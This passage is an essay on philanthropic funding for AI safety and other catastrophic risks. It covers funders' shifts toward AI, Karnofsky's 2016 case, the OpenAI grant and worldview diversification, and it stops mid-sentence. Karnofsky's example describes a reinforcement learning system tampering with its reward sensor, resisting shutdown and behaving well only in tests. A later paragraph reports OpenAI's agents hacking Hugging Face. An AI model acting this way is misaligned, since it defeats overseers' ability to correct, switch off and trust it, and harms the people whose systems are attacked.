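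Building a longer series from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcements also requires checking what each total includes. The $21.29 million announced for one earlier round included $9.62 million recommended through Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn had asked the fund to add to the announcement.

AI's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants may fall in 2026. The fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million this year across all its rounds, including three new ones on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. Each new round has a budget of $2 million to $4 million, so together they make up about 30% of the total. Unless some of that money goes to projects that also involve AI, AI's share cannot exceed about 70%.

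### Lightcone Commons

The S-process has become harder to run as applications have multiplied. According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), by a recommender who has taken part in four rounds, over 200 applications remained after a first filter in the 2026 round. The fund expects recommenders to spend about 30 hours on a round, which allows about nine minutes per application without leaving time for meetings. This recommender has always spent more than 30 hours, and still thought the process was clearly breaking down.

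Lightcone Commons, Habryka's new platform, keeps the curves but no longer requires evaluators to deal with every application. It also opens the process to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year. If one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another would give it up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 as usual and the second pays the rest.

Evaluators will therefore be able to concentrate on what they know, and the recommender with four rounds of experience plans by default to leave out anything outside their core interests. A project on volcanic eruptions or nuclear war will need an evaluator who cares about those subjects. At the launch of Lightcone Commons, Habryka named seven evaluators for the first round, including himself, and at least five of them are known mainly for work on AI. Funders can bring their own evaluators or choose projects directly, so those who care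 about other risks can still support work on them.

Habryka's provisional list of contributions to the first round comes to a little over $24 million:

- $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others put in $10 million;
- about $5 million from Moskovitz;
- at least $5 million from two anonymous donors;
- about $2 million each from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund;
- about $300,000 from two smaller donors.

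Habryka guessed that the smaller and anonymous donors would also lean towards AI, though he was unsure. He plans to announce the recommendations by 23 October 2026.

### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

From 2017 the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, the Centre for Effective Altruism project that housed it. The average grant was a little over $40,000. Many organisations received their first funding from the fund.

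The fund kept its broad longtermist remit even as its grants shifted to AI. Habryka, one of the managers, described the fund this summer as focused almost exclusively on shaping AI's development, with some money for community building and an occasional grant on another risk such as engineered pandemics. Neither he nor his colleagues gave a percentage for AI's share, so the shift can't be dated precisely.

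The managers announced the closure in August 2026. One of them explained the decision in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, writing in a personal capacity and warning that colleagues might disagree with parts of the explanation. The manager's first point is that few others made grants in AI safety in 2017, whereas several large programmes now pay for technical research, career changes, policy work and training.

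The manager also doubted that AI safety most needed more hours spent evaluating applications. The manager thought the ability to notice important ideas that others underrate was scarcer, and that grantmakers rarely develop it without years of doing the work themselves. The managers had other projects that seemed more valuable, including Lightcone Commons.

The last reason was legal. The manager had been keenest on some of the grants that are hardest for a charity to make, such as those to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy advocacy. These took disproportionate staff time and exposed the Centre for Effective Altruism to risk, so over time the manager had begun to limit what the fund would consider. The manager thought this was a reasonable tradeoff for the Centre, but expected the new fund to handle such grants better.

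The managers thought the fund's record reflected the judgement of particular people, so they didn't hand its name on to anyone else. Of the remaining $3.7 million or so, about $2.8 million will go to existing applicants and longtermist projects, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million will start the Transformative AI Fund.

The new fund's main areas are technical AI safety and AI governance, with supporting work such as training and forecasting. A small minority of grants may go to questions such as whether AI systems could have feelings that matter morally. EA Funds said that "for now" it would limit biosecurity and nuclear grants to projects that involve AI, because its staff currently see fewer opportunities in those fields and have limited expertise in them. It did not claim that the risks are smaller.

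The old managers left partly because the field was crowded, but the new team, led by Lowe Lundin, thinks small new projects are still short of money even though AI safety as a whole is not. A $25,000 grant can determine whether a pilot happens, and many large funders do not make grants that small. The new fund is starting with about $1 million, and most of its grants will be under $150,000. Its staff expect much more money to reach AI safety in the next few years and want organisations to exist that can use it.

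That is an argument for capacity in only one field. The old fund's remit covered a $40,000 application to study how to feed people after a large volcanic eruption, though the applicant's chances of getting a grant were poor by the end. The same application falls outside the new fund's remit.

### Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund

Longview Philanthropy set up the Emerging Challenges Fund at the suggestion of Giving What We Can, whose staff wanted an option for donors who preferred larger projects that are easier to understand. For the fund, originally called the Longtermism Fund, Longview reports more than 2,000 donors and more than $3.5 million in grants for work on advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons.

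In practice AI took most of the money here too. The Emerging Challenges Fund's report for 2024 lists about $1.3 million in new grants, including $733,000 to six European civil society organisations working on the EU's AI Act, $210,000 to a group promoting forms of deterrence that do not depend on nuclear weapons, and $150,000 for policy advice on both AI and biosecurity. The fund made six grants in 2025, and according to Longview Philanthropy's summary, all the work they supported concerned AI. The arms control work involved talks between the United States and China on AI and arms control, and the biosecurity work involved research on AI's potential to speed up biological misuse. The fund's remit still covered three risks, but nearly all of its 2025 grants would have qualified for the Transformative AI Fund.

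Longview closed the fund in 2026 because running a public fund well across several causes takes sustained attention, and its staff think their advantage is in advising major donors. In 2025 the fund raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors, an average of about $690 each, while Longview as a whole directed over $50 million.

The closure may hurt the grantees less than it hurts the donors. Michael Townsend of Giving What We Can noted that the fund often paid for projects that somebody else would have paid for anyway (Townsend 2023, *Evaluation report*). By 2024 the managers said they aimed to find gaps that other donors could not or would not fill, so the overlap may have shrunk.

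Longview still runs its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, and it began 2026 with six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons, a much more even split than in its public fund's grants. In 2025 its nuclear team helped launch a $10 million consortium to revive philanthropic interest in the subject.

### What the closures left small donors

Giving What We Can had split its Risks and Resilience Fund equally between the two closing funds because Townsend found no clear reason to prefer either. Longview now suggests that former Emerging Challenges Fund donors give to the Risks and Resilience Fund, although until now part of its money has gone to the Emerging Challenges Fund.

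Giving What We Can will still send donations received before October 2026 to the two closing funds, which will each hold a final round late this year. Where later donations go depends on evaluations it has not finished. It expects results for Longview's nuclear fund by December. If they are good, it will send part of the money there, but not all of it, because nuclear policy is only one way of reducing catastrophic risk and its donors hold a variety of views. The rest will wait for a wider set of evaluations in early 2027. If those don't identify a fund the staff can rely on, they will choose projects themselves with expert advice.

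For now, small donors can have their money held until 2027 or pick a fund that Giving What We Can has not evaluated. Its donation platform lists three such funds: the Transformative AI Fund, Longview's nuclear fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund run by Founders Pledge, another charity adviser. Only the Founders Pledge fund covers catastrophic risks in general. Townsend wrote in 2023 that Giving What We Can hoped to evaluate that fund in 2024, but it has not yet done so.

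### The newer large donors

The money that small donors lost access to is tiny next to what the newer large donors expect to give. No official source adds up their spending, but one volunteer has published estimates of what each funder gives to AI safety, based on public statements and a good deal of guesswork.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | How the compiler reached the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
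| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Doubled the rise in its published total between the end of 2025 and June |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | Guessed from $130M in grants so far and a plan to give $1B across all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | Took the figure from a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Took the middle of its planned range |
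| Lightcone Commons | none | $20M | Used the expected size of its first round |

If these estimates are right, the first three funders' combined spending will rise from $90 million to $700 million in a year. That $700 million would equal most of what the same compiler expects Coefficient Giving to spend on AI in 2026.

The totals probably overstate the increase, because some money may be counted twice. Tallinn's money is in both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, and Longview often recommends grants that somebody else pays for. The compiler accepts that rows can overlap but thinks correcting for this wouldn't change the broad picture. Longview's 2026 estimate is the least reliable, because it assumes the second half of the year will match an unusually large first half.

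The table also counts money that isn't for AI safety. Longview's totals include its nuclear work, and Macroscopic's $100 million covers all its giving, including animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million most likely falls under its AI resilience programme, which isn't limited to AI safety either. The foundation hasn't published a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much of that money will go to AI risk and how much to biosecurity.

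## The case for putting AI first

Most of the funders described so far have moved towards AI. Holden Karnofsky set out the case for this in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in May 2016, when he made AI a priority for Open Philanthropy. He argued that transformative AI might arrive within twenty years, that it could cause a global catastrophe, that few funders were trying to prevent one, and that useful work could start straight away.

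### The 2016 argument

Karnofsky held his estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 with "moderate robustness" and was much surer that the chance was at least 1%. He chose a twenty-year period because donors who build up a field often wait decades for results, so a danger twenty years off is already urgent for them. If he had thought the chance negligible over that period, he would still have kept AI as a focus area, but with a lower priority. He also thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away.

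He expected AI to do more good than harm overall, but he saw two routes to catastrophe. The first was misuse, in which AI might speed up the invention of an enormously powerful technology that a dictator or a terrorist group then got hold of. The second was an accident, in which a capable system pursues the goal its programmers wrote down rather than the one they meant. In his example, a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, might discover that it can tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and that it should then stop people from switching it off. It might behave well in every test, because it could find this strategy only once it was sophisticated and had wide access to the real world. Companies racing each other might skip the precautions.

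Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident was likely enough to matter given the stakes, though not probable, since he expected people to take measures against it. He put less weight on job losses, which would probably build up gradually and fall short of a global catastrophe.

He concluded that AI was an outlier in importance. Its stakes were so much higher than those of the American policy causes Open Philanthropy had looked at that they made up for the long odds. He could think of no other development as likely to transform the world in the same period, with such a wide gap between its best and worst outcomes. But he did not compare AI with engineered pandemics in any detail, so his argument supports making AI a high priority without settling how much money should go to it rather than to biosecurity.

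Karnofsky argued that AI risk was neglected. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier and briefer investigation with the same main title, put the annual budgets of the two best-known institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, at about $1 million each. Karnofsky knew of no large private funder apart from Elon Musk, who had given $10 million and was now backing the new nonprofit OpenAI. He acknowledged that the AI companies might end up covering every useful angle themselves. The claim of neglect has weakened more with time than his other three, since several funders may each give AI safety $100 million or more this year.

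His biggest reservation had been tractability. He used to think future AI would be so unlike today's that early technical work would prove irrelevant. He changed his mind partly because of the twenty-year estimate, since transformative AI that comes soon is more likely to resemble what researchers already have. He had also talked to researchers about specific open problems, such as getting a system to learn people's values from their behaviour, or to notice when its situation no longer resembles its training. He was more cautious about policy work because he thought government regulation at that point would probably do harm by slowing the development of useful systems.

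He also argued that even if the first projects turned out to be useless, paying for them would leave more technically trained people thinking about the risk. Much of the original case for putting AI first was therefore a case for building capacity specific to AI risk, and a good part of the early money went to that.

Karnofsky tested his view on AI researchers he did not know well. He and his colleagues asked for 35 conversations and had 25, and they met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, which made them slightly more confident. This evidence is weak, because a few prominent researchers whom they suspected of being highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of those who did talk had not thought much about the question. The reservations Karnofsky listed included the risk of an echo chamber and the possibility that preventing catastrophic accidents would turn out to be fairly easy.

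### Why low odds were enough

A month before, *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) had described the approach to risk that made this a reasonable bet. Open Philanthropy was trying to maximise expected value, so it would back a project that was more than 90% likely to fail if the benefits of success were large enough. Karnofsky compared two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 90% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He regarded them as equally good.

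Karnofsky expected much of the best philanthropy to look like the second grant. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. Katharine McCormick, by one historian's account, was the only funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. A donor with one such success and many failures would still have done very well. One objection is that people remember the successes and forget the donors who took similar risks and failed. Karnofsky replied that each donor in his examples would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue, so the examples did not come from a huge pool.

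This can be illustrated for AI with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance of transformative AI in the period, a 5% chance that it would then kill everyone, and a 1% chance that $100 million of early work would prevent that. Together, these give a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving 8 billion people, or 400,000 lives on average. Each life would cost $250, compared with $2,000 for the certain grant in Karnofsky's example. The AI money is the better buy even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing, and even counting only people alive today. But if the chance of everyone dying is 0.5% rather than 5%, each life costs $2,500 and the certain grant is the better buy. Nobody can estimate any of these probabilities to within a factor of ten with much confidence.

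Karnofsky was willing to bet on AI because he thought the chance of transformative AI was at least 10%, and that other people could give positive reasons for thinking so. He had spent years rejecting the argument that even an infinitesimal chance of success can make a cause the best choice if the cause is important enough.

Under hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence before making a grant, defer to expert opinion, or go to great lengths to avoid intellectual bubbles, because it believed each of these rules would screen out the biggest successes. Karnofsky instead asked staff to seek out the best counterarguments, disclose their relationships to decision-makers, and consider how much damage a project could do if it was misguided. These checks depend on the judgement of the same staff who favour the grant.

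Outsiders could also check the approach by counting its successes. In December 2016, Wildeford proposed such a study in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 to have it carried out. Successes are especially hard to count for AI risk, because a success would be a catastrophe that didn't happen.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Three years earlier he had held a different view. In *Flow-through effects*, a GiveWell blog post from May 2013, he argued that helping people makes them better able to solve other problems. A donor who buys bednets against malaria also contributes indirectly to whatever the survivors go on to do, and these indirect benefits might be larger than the direct ones. So even a donor convinced that one problem matters most might do better by funding work on another.

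Two people who later supported the AI cause disagreed in the comments. The philosopher Toby Ord said that the indirect effects of economic growth could be good but still tiny compared with the direct effects of well-chosen aid. Nick Beckstead doubted that spending on bednets would do more for a narrow problem, such as tracking asteroids, than spending on the problem itself.

Karnofsky answered Beckstead with an example in which working on one problem has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, and working on a harder one has a 0.1% chance of saving a million. Counting only direct effects, working on the harder problem is ten times better. But each person saved has a 1% chance of taking up the remaining problem, with the same 0.1% chance of solving it, so solving the easy problem gives about a 1% chance of solving the hard one too. Karnofsky thought this made working on the easy problem ten times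 better. He seems to have left out that the easy problem gets solved only one time in ten, and including that makes the two about equal. Beckstead instead objected that the example works only when success is all-or-nothing and changes the world, and Karnofsky agreed.

That July, Karnofsky (2013) applied the same outlook to global catastrophes in *Empowerment and Catastrophic Risk*. He argued that faster economic and technological progress might bring an engineered pandemic sooner, but would also bring defences sooner, so the dangerous period between the two would probably shrink. He thought that nobody had yet imagined many of the worst risks, and he saw few cases that clearly called for a particular action against a particular risk.

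He allowed that slower progress might be safer if somebody identified a danger before it was technologically possible and had a promising plan to avert it, but he knew of no compelling example at the time. AI as he described it in 2016 comes close, though he still regarded slowing the technology down as a drawback.

Karnofsky (2014), in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, explained how someone could care a great deal about future generations and still give to GiveWell's charities. If a donor isn't convinced that there are good opportunities to make an enormous difference, it is rational for her to make a smaller one that is robustly positive. This reasoning stops applying once she thinks she has found an opportunity to make an enormous difference. To put AI first, Karnofsky had to become convinced that AI risk was real and that money could help, but he could keep his belief in general progress.

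For years, Holden Karnofsky was not convinced by the case for prioritizing AI risk. He met people worried about AI in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and found their ideas interesting. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the views of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and he took this to mean that the experts had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to make. By 2012 he had a guess at the main one. MIRI seemed to assume that powerful AI would be an agent, which chooses and carries out actions, but he thought people could build it as a tool, which only supplies information for a person to use.

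Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published in September, summarised what happened next, and Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gave his full account:

- In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and got to know people who worked on AI. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them.
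- In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI more capable than people. Karnofsky would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it got a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that there was a real problem. None of the critics Karnofsky read made his argument about tools and agents.
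- Progress in reinforcement learning suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools.
- Reports from the January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, mentioned earlier, convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

He decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the risks mixed technical and social questions that no discipline was responsible for. During 2015 he also came to expect transformative AI sooner.

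Most of this evidence was about how other people reacted. It removed one good reason for dismissing the risk but doesn't establish how large the risk is. Karnofsky called his reasons "far from conclusive" and said he had sympathy for people who still held his old views.

In the same account, he says he used to be pessimistic about any project without feedback loops, meaning chances to try something, see the result and adjust. Reading about the history of philanthropy and science persuaded him that people had sometimes achieved a lot by reasoning alone, though he still thought effective altruists gave feedback too little weight. His change of view made the AI work easier to support, since a funder gets almost no feedback on whether a catastrophe has become less likely.

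### From 10% to the default path

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to replace Karnofsky's rough estimate with a model. Using the human brain and its evolution as guides, she estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when someone could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. Her assumptions are easy to inspect, but the different biological comparisons gave answers many orders of magnitude apart, so the result depends heavily on the weight given to each.

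Karnofsky took the argument further in a series of essays, "The Most Important Century", which he summarised on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks it more likely than not that this century will see AI able to do all the key tasks people do to advance science and technology. If so, thousands of years' worth of change might happen in a much shorter time. A better than even chance by 2100 is compatible with the 2016 claim of a 10% chance by 2036, though it sounds far more confident. The series adds a claim about the scale of the stakes, but it bears less on how urgently a funder should act in any given year.

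Alexander Berger took longer to be persuaded. He had ranked AI below biosecurity and geoengineering in 2014, and he spent most of the following decade on global health and American policy. In his 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, he wrote that he had been glad his colleagues worked on AI but had doubted it was as important or tractable as they thought. In each of the last few years he half expected progress to slow, but it didn't. He now sees continued fast progress as the default.

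His evidence was mostly about what AI systems can do. He cited two measures of their abilities that showed no sign of slowing, examples of AI systems doing large engineering tasks, and benchmarks that models had passed sooner than most experts and skilled forecasters had predicted. The people who expected powerful AI soon had made better predictions than he had. In a footnote he conceded that extrapolating from recent gains is how investment bubbles form.

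This evidence supports Karnofsky's claim about timing, though it can't confirm his number. If transformative AI arrives before 2036, people who gave it a 10% or a 1% chance will all look too cautious, and if it doesn't, neither group will have been shown wrong. Comparing Berger's expectations with his colleagues' is more informative because it covers several years of predictions.

Berger's account is less relevant to Karnofsky's other claims. Faster progress makes the problem more urgent but not more neglected, and its effect on tractability is mixed. Berger reports that better models made safety experiments more useful, but a funder who expects powerful AI within a few years has less time to grow a field, which was the main thing Karnofsky proposed to do in 2016.

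### The OpenAI grant

Karnofsky warned in 2016 that it would be easy to do harm in this field while trying to do good. He worried that drawing attention to the risks would lead to exaggerated press coverage and premature regulation, which would turn AI researchers against the subject. He also worried about promoting lines of research that leading experts had not endorsed. He did not mention that a grant might help to speed up AI itself, which is now the harm that critics raise most often about his largest early grant.

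In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. In return, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other member (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The money was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it as it chose. According to Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art in AI research.

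Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Five months later, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it funds.

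*An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman 2017) was an early criticism of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money did not matter much to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else from the deal, most likely an endorsement as a safety organisation from the main funder of AI safety.

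In an EA Forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender answered the more common complaint, that the grant helped to create OpenAI. The defender said OpenAI would have existed anyway, and that its co-founder Sam Altman had not been pressing for the money. His approach was closer to a friendly invitation, which Open Philanthropy was free to decline. The defender also said that Karnofsky, as a board member, had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to show what difference any one board member made.

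This is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI owes its existence to the grant, but the $30 million may still have let OpenAI do more research or turn down worse offers from other investors. It also supports Hoffman's argument, because the less OpenAI needed the money, the more likely the endorsement was the valuable part of the deal. The only evidence that the board seat helped is still testimony. Karnofsky told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the seat let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early stage, but nobody can point to a decision that would clearly have gone differently without him.

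The grant also shows a weakness in the reasoning about low odds. A grant with a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to one does harm on average, but nobody can tell those two probabilities apart by looking at results. Karnofsky's rule of considering the worst plausible case was meant for this situation, but it is much harder to apply to a company trying to build advanced AI than to a training course.

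### What the early bets achieved

Coefficient Giving now counts its early AI work among its greatest successes. Berger told Smith that the bets "look quite prescient". In his 2026 letter, Berger lists the work alongside lives saved by health grants, a malaria vaccine, new housing laws and better conditions for farm animals. He writes that Coefficient Giving jump-started the field of AI safety and supported people who went on to do important work in it. This is the only one of the five achievements whose result is a field of work.

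It is more accurate to say that Open Philanthropy helped a tiny field become a large one than that it started the field. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were already working in it, and Musk had committed his $10 million before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant.

MATS, the Berkeley training programme, is Berger's main example. It has grown from a first cohort of five fellows and now admits 4% to 7% of applicants. By its own count, more than 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. Berger adds that they make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies and government institutes. He discloses that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025.

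Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how many of these people MATS brought into the field. The programme rejects more than nine in ten applicants, so it can choose people who are already skilled and committed, many of whom would have found safety jobs anyway. Comparing the last applicants admitted with the first ones rejected would give a better idea of what the programme adds, but it would still measure careers rather than risk. Some alumni work at the companies building the most capable systems, and people disagree about whether their work makes those systems safer or mainly easier to sell.

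Redwood Research is a more direct example. When OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside investigators. Coefficient had helped Redwood get started, and Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise clearly would not exist without philanthropy. The investigation is a public service that early funding made possible. But Redwood came in after the attack, to explain it, and Open Philanthropy had supported OpenAI itself in 2017.

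Berger also said that the world was now seeing exactly what his colleagues had predicted. That is good evidence that they understood the problem early, and some reason to trust their judgement on related questions. It is much weaker evidence that their grants reduced the risk, because a funder who made the same predictions in 2016 and then paid for useless research would look just as far-sighted today. Berger's staff had been disappointed by some earlier technical grants, and he writes that Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well. It spreads its AI money across work that seems useful in many possible futures.

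The best argument for the early grants is that they increased the number of people working on AI safety, which holds even without proof that they have already lowered the risk. In 2016 there were few people for a funder to support, however much money it had. By 2025 Coefficient could make more than 200 technical safety grants in a year, partly because it had spent a decade paying to train people and start organisations. If the next few years decide how dangerous AI turns out to be, there would not be time to train these people from scratch, so it helps that they are already available. How useful that is depends on whether they can find something that works.

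## The case for spreading money across several named risks

In December 2016, seven months after making AI risk a priority, Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy would also fund causes that its own best guess might rank much lower. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. One worldview might favour health charities with good evidence, another farm animal welfare, and another reducing global catastrophic risks. Worldview diversification means putting significant resources, though not necessarily equal amounts, behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

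### The reasons for worldview diversification

Karnofsky began with the case against spreading money. GiveWell estimated at the time that a donor could save a year of human life for about $100 by paying for bednets. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar, and Karnofsky supposed that each hen gained two years of life that was 25% better. That is equivalent to 100 hen-years per dollar, or one cent per hen-year. The campaigns are therefore 10,000 times better than bednets if a hen's year matters as much as a person's, and worthless if hens don't suffer in a way that matters. The two are equally good only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen-years, and it would be quite a coincidence if that were the correct ratio. So one worldview is probably far better than the others, and a funder who doesn't mind the risk of achieving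 nothing might as well spend everything on its best guess.

Karnofsky didn't mind that risk either, but he thought a funder should still spread its money if it is very unsure which worldview is best and if returns fall steeply as more money goes to any one of them. He guessed that in areas such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, tens of millions of dollars a year could pay for the best opportunities, and that beyond that, ten times the money would do only about twice the good.

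He illustrated this with ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the rest. One share of the budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview and 5 in the best one. In his example, ten shares in the same worldview do only twice as much good as one, so putting the whole budget into the best worldview produces 2 × 5 = 10 units. Giving one share to each produces 5 + 9 = 14, so spreading does more good even when the funder knows which worldview looks best.

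In his second argument, he treats the worldviews as people with different values who make an agreement before they know which of them will be rich. Each could promise that, if rich, they would pay for the others' best opportunities as well as their own. By the same estimate of returns, the rich one would lose about half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and each of the others would gain far more than that.

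The remaining reasons are practical. Staff who know several fields can move money quickly if the funder changes its mind, and they can advise donors who hold different views. A funder that backs ten long shots in different causes can hope for at least one success, and if none succeeds, it has some evidence that it is choosing badly. Karnofsky also thought that variety helped with recruitment and made the organisation's motives easier for journalists to understand. He didn't think spreading money made sense for small funders, such as someone giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

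### Why it protects malaria nets more than biosecurity

In Karnofsky's example, spreading money is the better choice unless the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Past that point, doubling its results adds more than the other nine could together. He accepted that the argument fails when one worldview's opportunities look orders of magnitude better.

Longtermists typically claim a gap of that kind. Cotra explained the consequence in a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. A longtermist may think the future is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present. On that view, even a small chance of improving the future is worth more than helping people today, and so is saving the money until a better opportunity appears. Diminishing returns on AI spending would therefore never justify moving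 money from AI to malaria.

Open Philanthropy protects its health budget by refusing to let one worldview's estimate of its own importance decide how the money is divided. Karnofsky thought the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable in importance, partly because he distrusted the calculations that put them so far apart. Cotra compared longtermist reasoning to a train going to "crazy town", which some of her colleagues would rather leave before it reaches the conclusion that only existential risks matter, meaning those that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. She had come to sympathise with them after following the argument further and finding stranger conclusions.

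Cotra saw three ways to set the shares. A funder can follow how likely it thinks each worldview is to be right, how much is at stake according to each, or the bargains that supporters of each worldview would have struck in advance, as in Karnofsky's second argument. She wanted to use a mixture, with perhaps a quarter of the money following the bargains. The date of the bargain is hard to choose. If the parties had met at the beginning of the universe, the longtermist would have traded away nearly all influence in small universes for more in the largest one. Cotra preferred to ask what staff at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy expected when they started around 2010. They were surprised by how cheaply they could help chickens, so with that starting point animals should get more than their original share.

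These methods determine how much money goes to longtermism, but not how that money should be split between AI and pandemics.

The sums they protect can be very large. Coefficient Giving first allocated $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 and has since raised that to $1 billion, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Coefficient called the increase a one-off surge. If the $2 billion that Smith expected it to give away this year includes the surge, about half will go to GiveWell's charities, up from the 9% implied by the first allocation.

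### Reasons that apply inside the longtermist budget

Cotra said Open Philanthropy worked on both AI and biosecurity because of diminishing returns. Staff thought AI was probably the bigger problem, but that the last dollar they spent on it would do less good than it could in biosecurity.

Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone saves the same future as preventing an equally deadly AI catastrophe, so a funder choosing between them can ignore the size of that future and compare only how much each dollar lowers the two probabilities. A longtermist may still discount pandemics because survivors might rebuild, but that discount is much smaller than the one longtermists apply to global health.

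Uncertainty about the size of each risk is a weaker reason to spread money than it may seem. A funder who thinks AI is between one and nine times as important as biosecurity, and who doesn't mind risk, should use the average of those estimates. But uncertainty is a reason to distrust extreme ratios, which are more likely than moderate ones to contain a large mistake. It is also a reason to keep staff in several fields, because the ranking may change, as Open Philanthropy's did between 2014 and 2016. Hiring experts takes time, as Open Philanthropy found when it struggled to staff its technical safety work.

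The argument from neglect has changed the most. Cotra said that longtermist staff had talked themselves into prioritising causes that only about ten people worked on, so they spent most of their effort persuading people that the work was reasonable at all. Her example was global catastrophic biological risks, as opposed to biological risks in general. The same was once true of AI. AI safety now attracts much more money, so small fields elsewhere have a stronger claim to be neglected by comparison than they had in 2016.

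Cotra also described a shift at Open Philanthropy away from the three large worldviews towards ten or twenty smaller buckets. Staff would estimate each bucket's cost-effectiveness, then consider qualities that are harder to measure, such as how soon they would learn whether the work was succeeding and how easily they could fool themselves. Improving vaccine manufacturing scores well on both, because progress is visible and there are experts to consult. Paying an untested person to take a machine learning degree in the hope of AI safety research scores worse, and bunkers may have the worst feedback. Staff would fund the low scorers only if their estimated returns were higher. This approach favours biosecurity over much of the early AI spending.

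### Does risk aversion favour spreading?

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, has examined whether donors should maximise expected value at all. Its *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* is part of a series meant partly to test the claim that maximising expected value puts existential risk above everything else. *An Introduction to the CRAFT Sequence*, also from Rethink Priorities, covers how to split a given sum. The organisation's earlier model could rank causes but not turn the ranking into a portfolio, so its researchers built new tools for that.

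Risk aversion can mean several things, and they point in different directions:

- A donor may hate the thought of having made no difference. Spreading across catastrophic risks barely helps this donor. If each of four grants had a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, there would still be about a 99.96% chance that none of them did. The donor should leave catastrophic risk altogether and buy bednets.
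- A donor may care most about avoiding the worst outcomes. This donor should concentrate on whichever risk is most likely to end in extinction, and for many longtermists that is AI.
- A donor may distrust probabilities that rest on little evidence. Pandemics have a long history and AI takeover has none, so this donor will move some money from AI to biosecurity.

Distrust of shaky probabilities is the only argument that clearly supports spreading money among named risks, and it favours better-understood risks, such as volcanic eruptions, over wholly new kinds of weapon.

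Rethink Priorities now lets donors act on such models. In May, it launched a fund (Rethink Priorities, 2026) that divides donations between global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, after modelling donors' possible attitudes to risk along with moral weights and the value of future benefits. The fund gives to other giving funds, so the split between AI and other catastrophic risks will depend largely on which ones it picks.

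### Biosecurity

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who joined Open Philanthropy in 2019, runs Coefficient's work on biosecurity. He plans for the worst cases, in which a pathogen kills nearly everyone it infects and civilisation might collapse. Most earlier work against such pathogens concentrated on preventing their release or on advanced medicines. Prevention may fail, though, and new medicines may not reach enough people in time. The plan that Coefficient Giving describes therefore has four parts:

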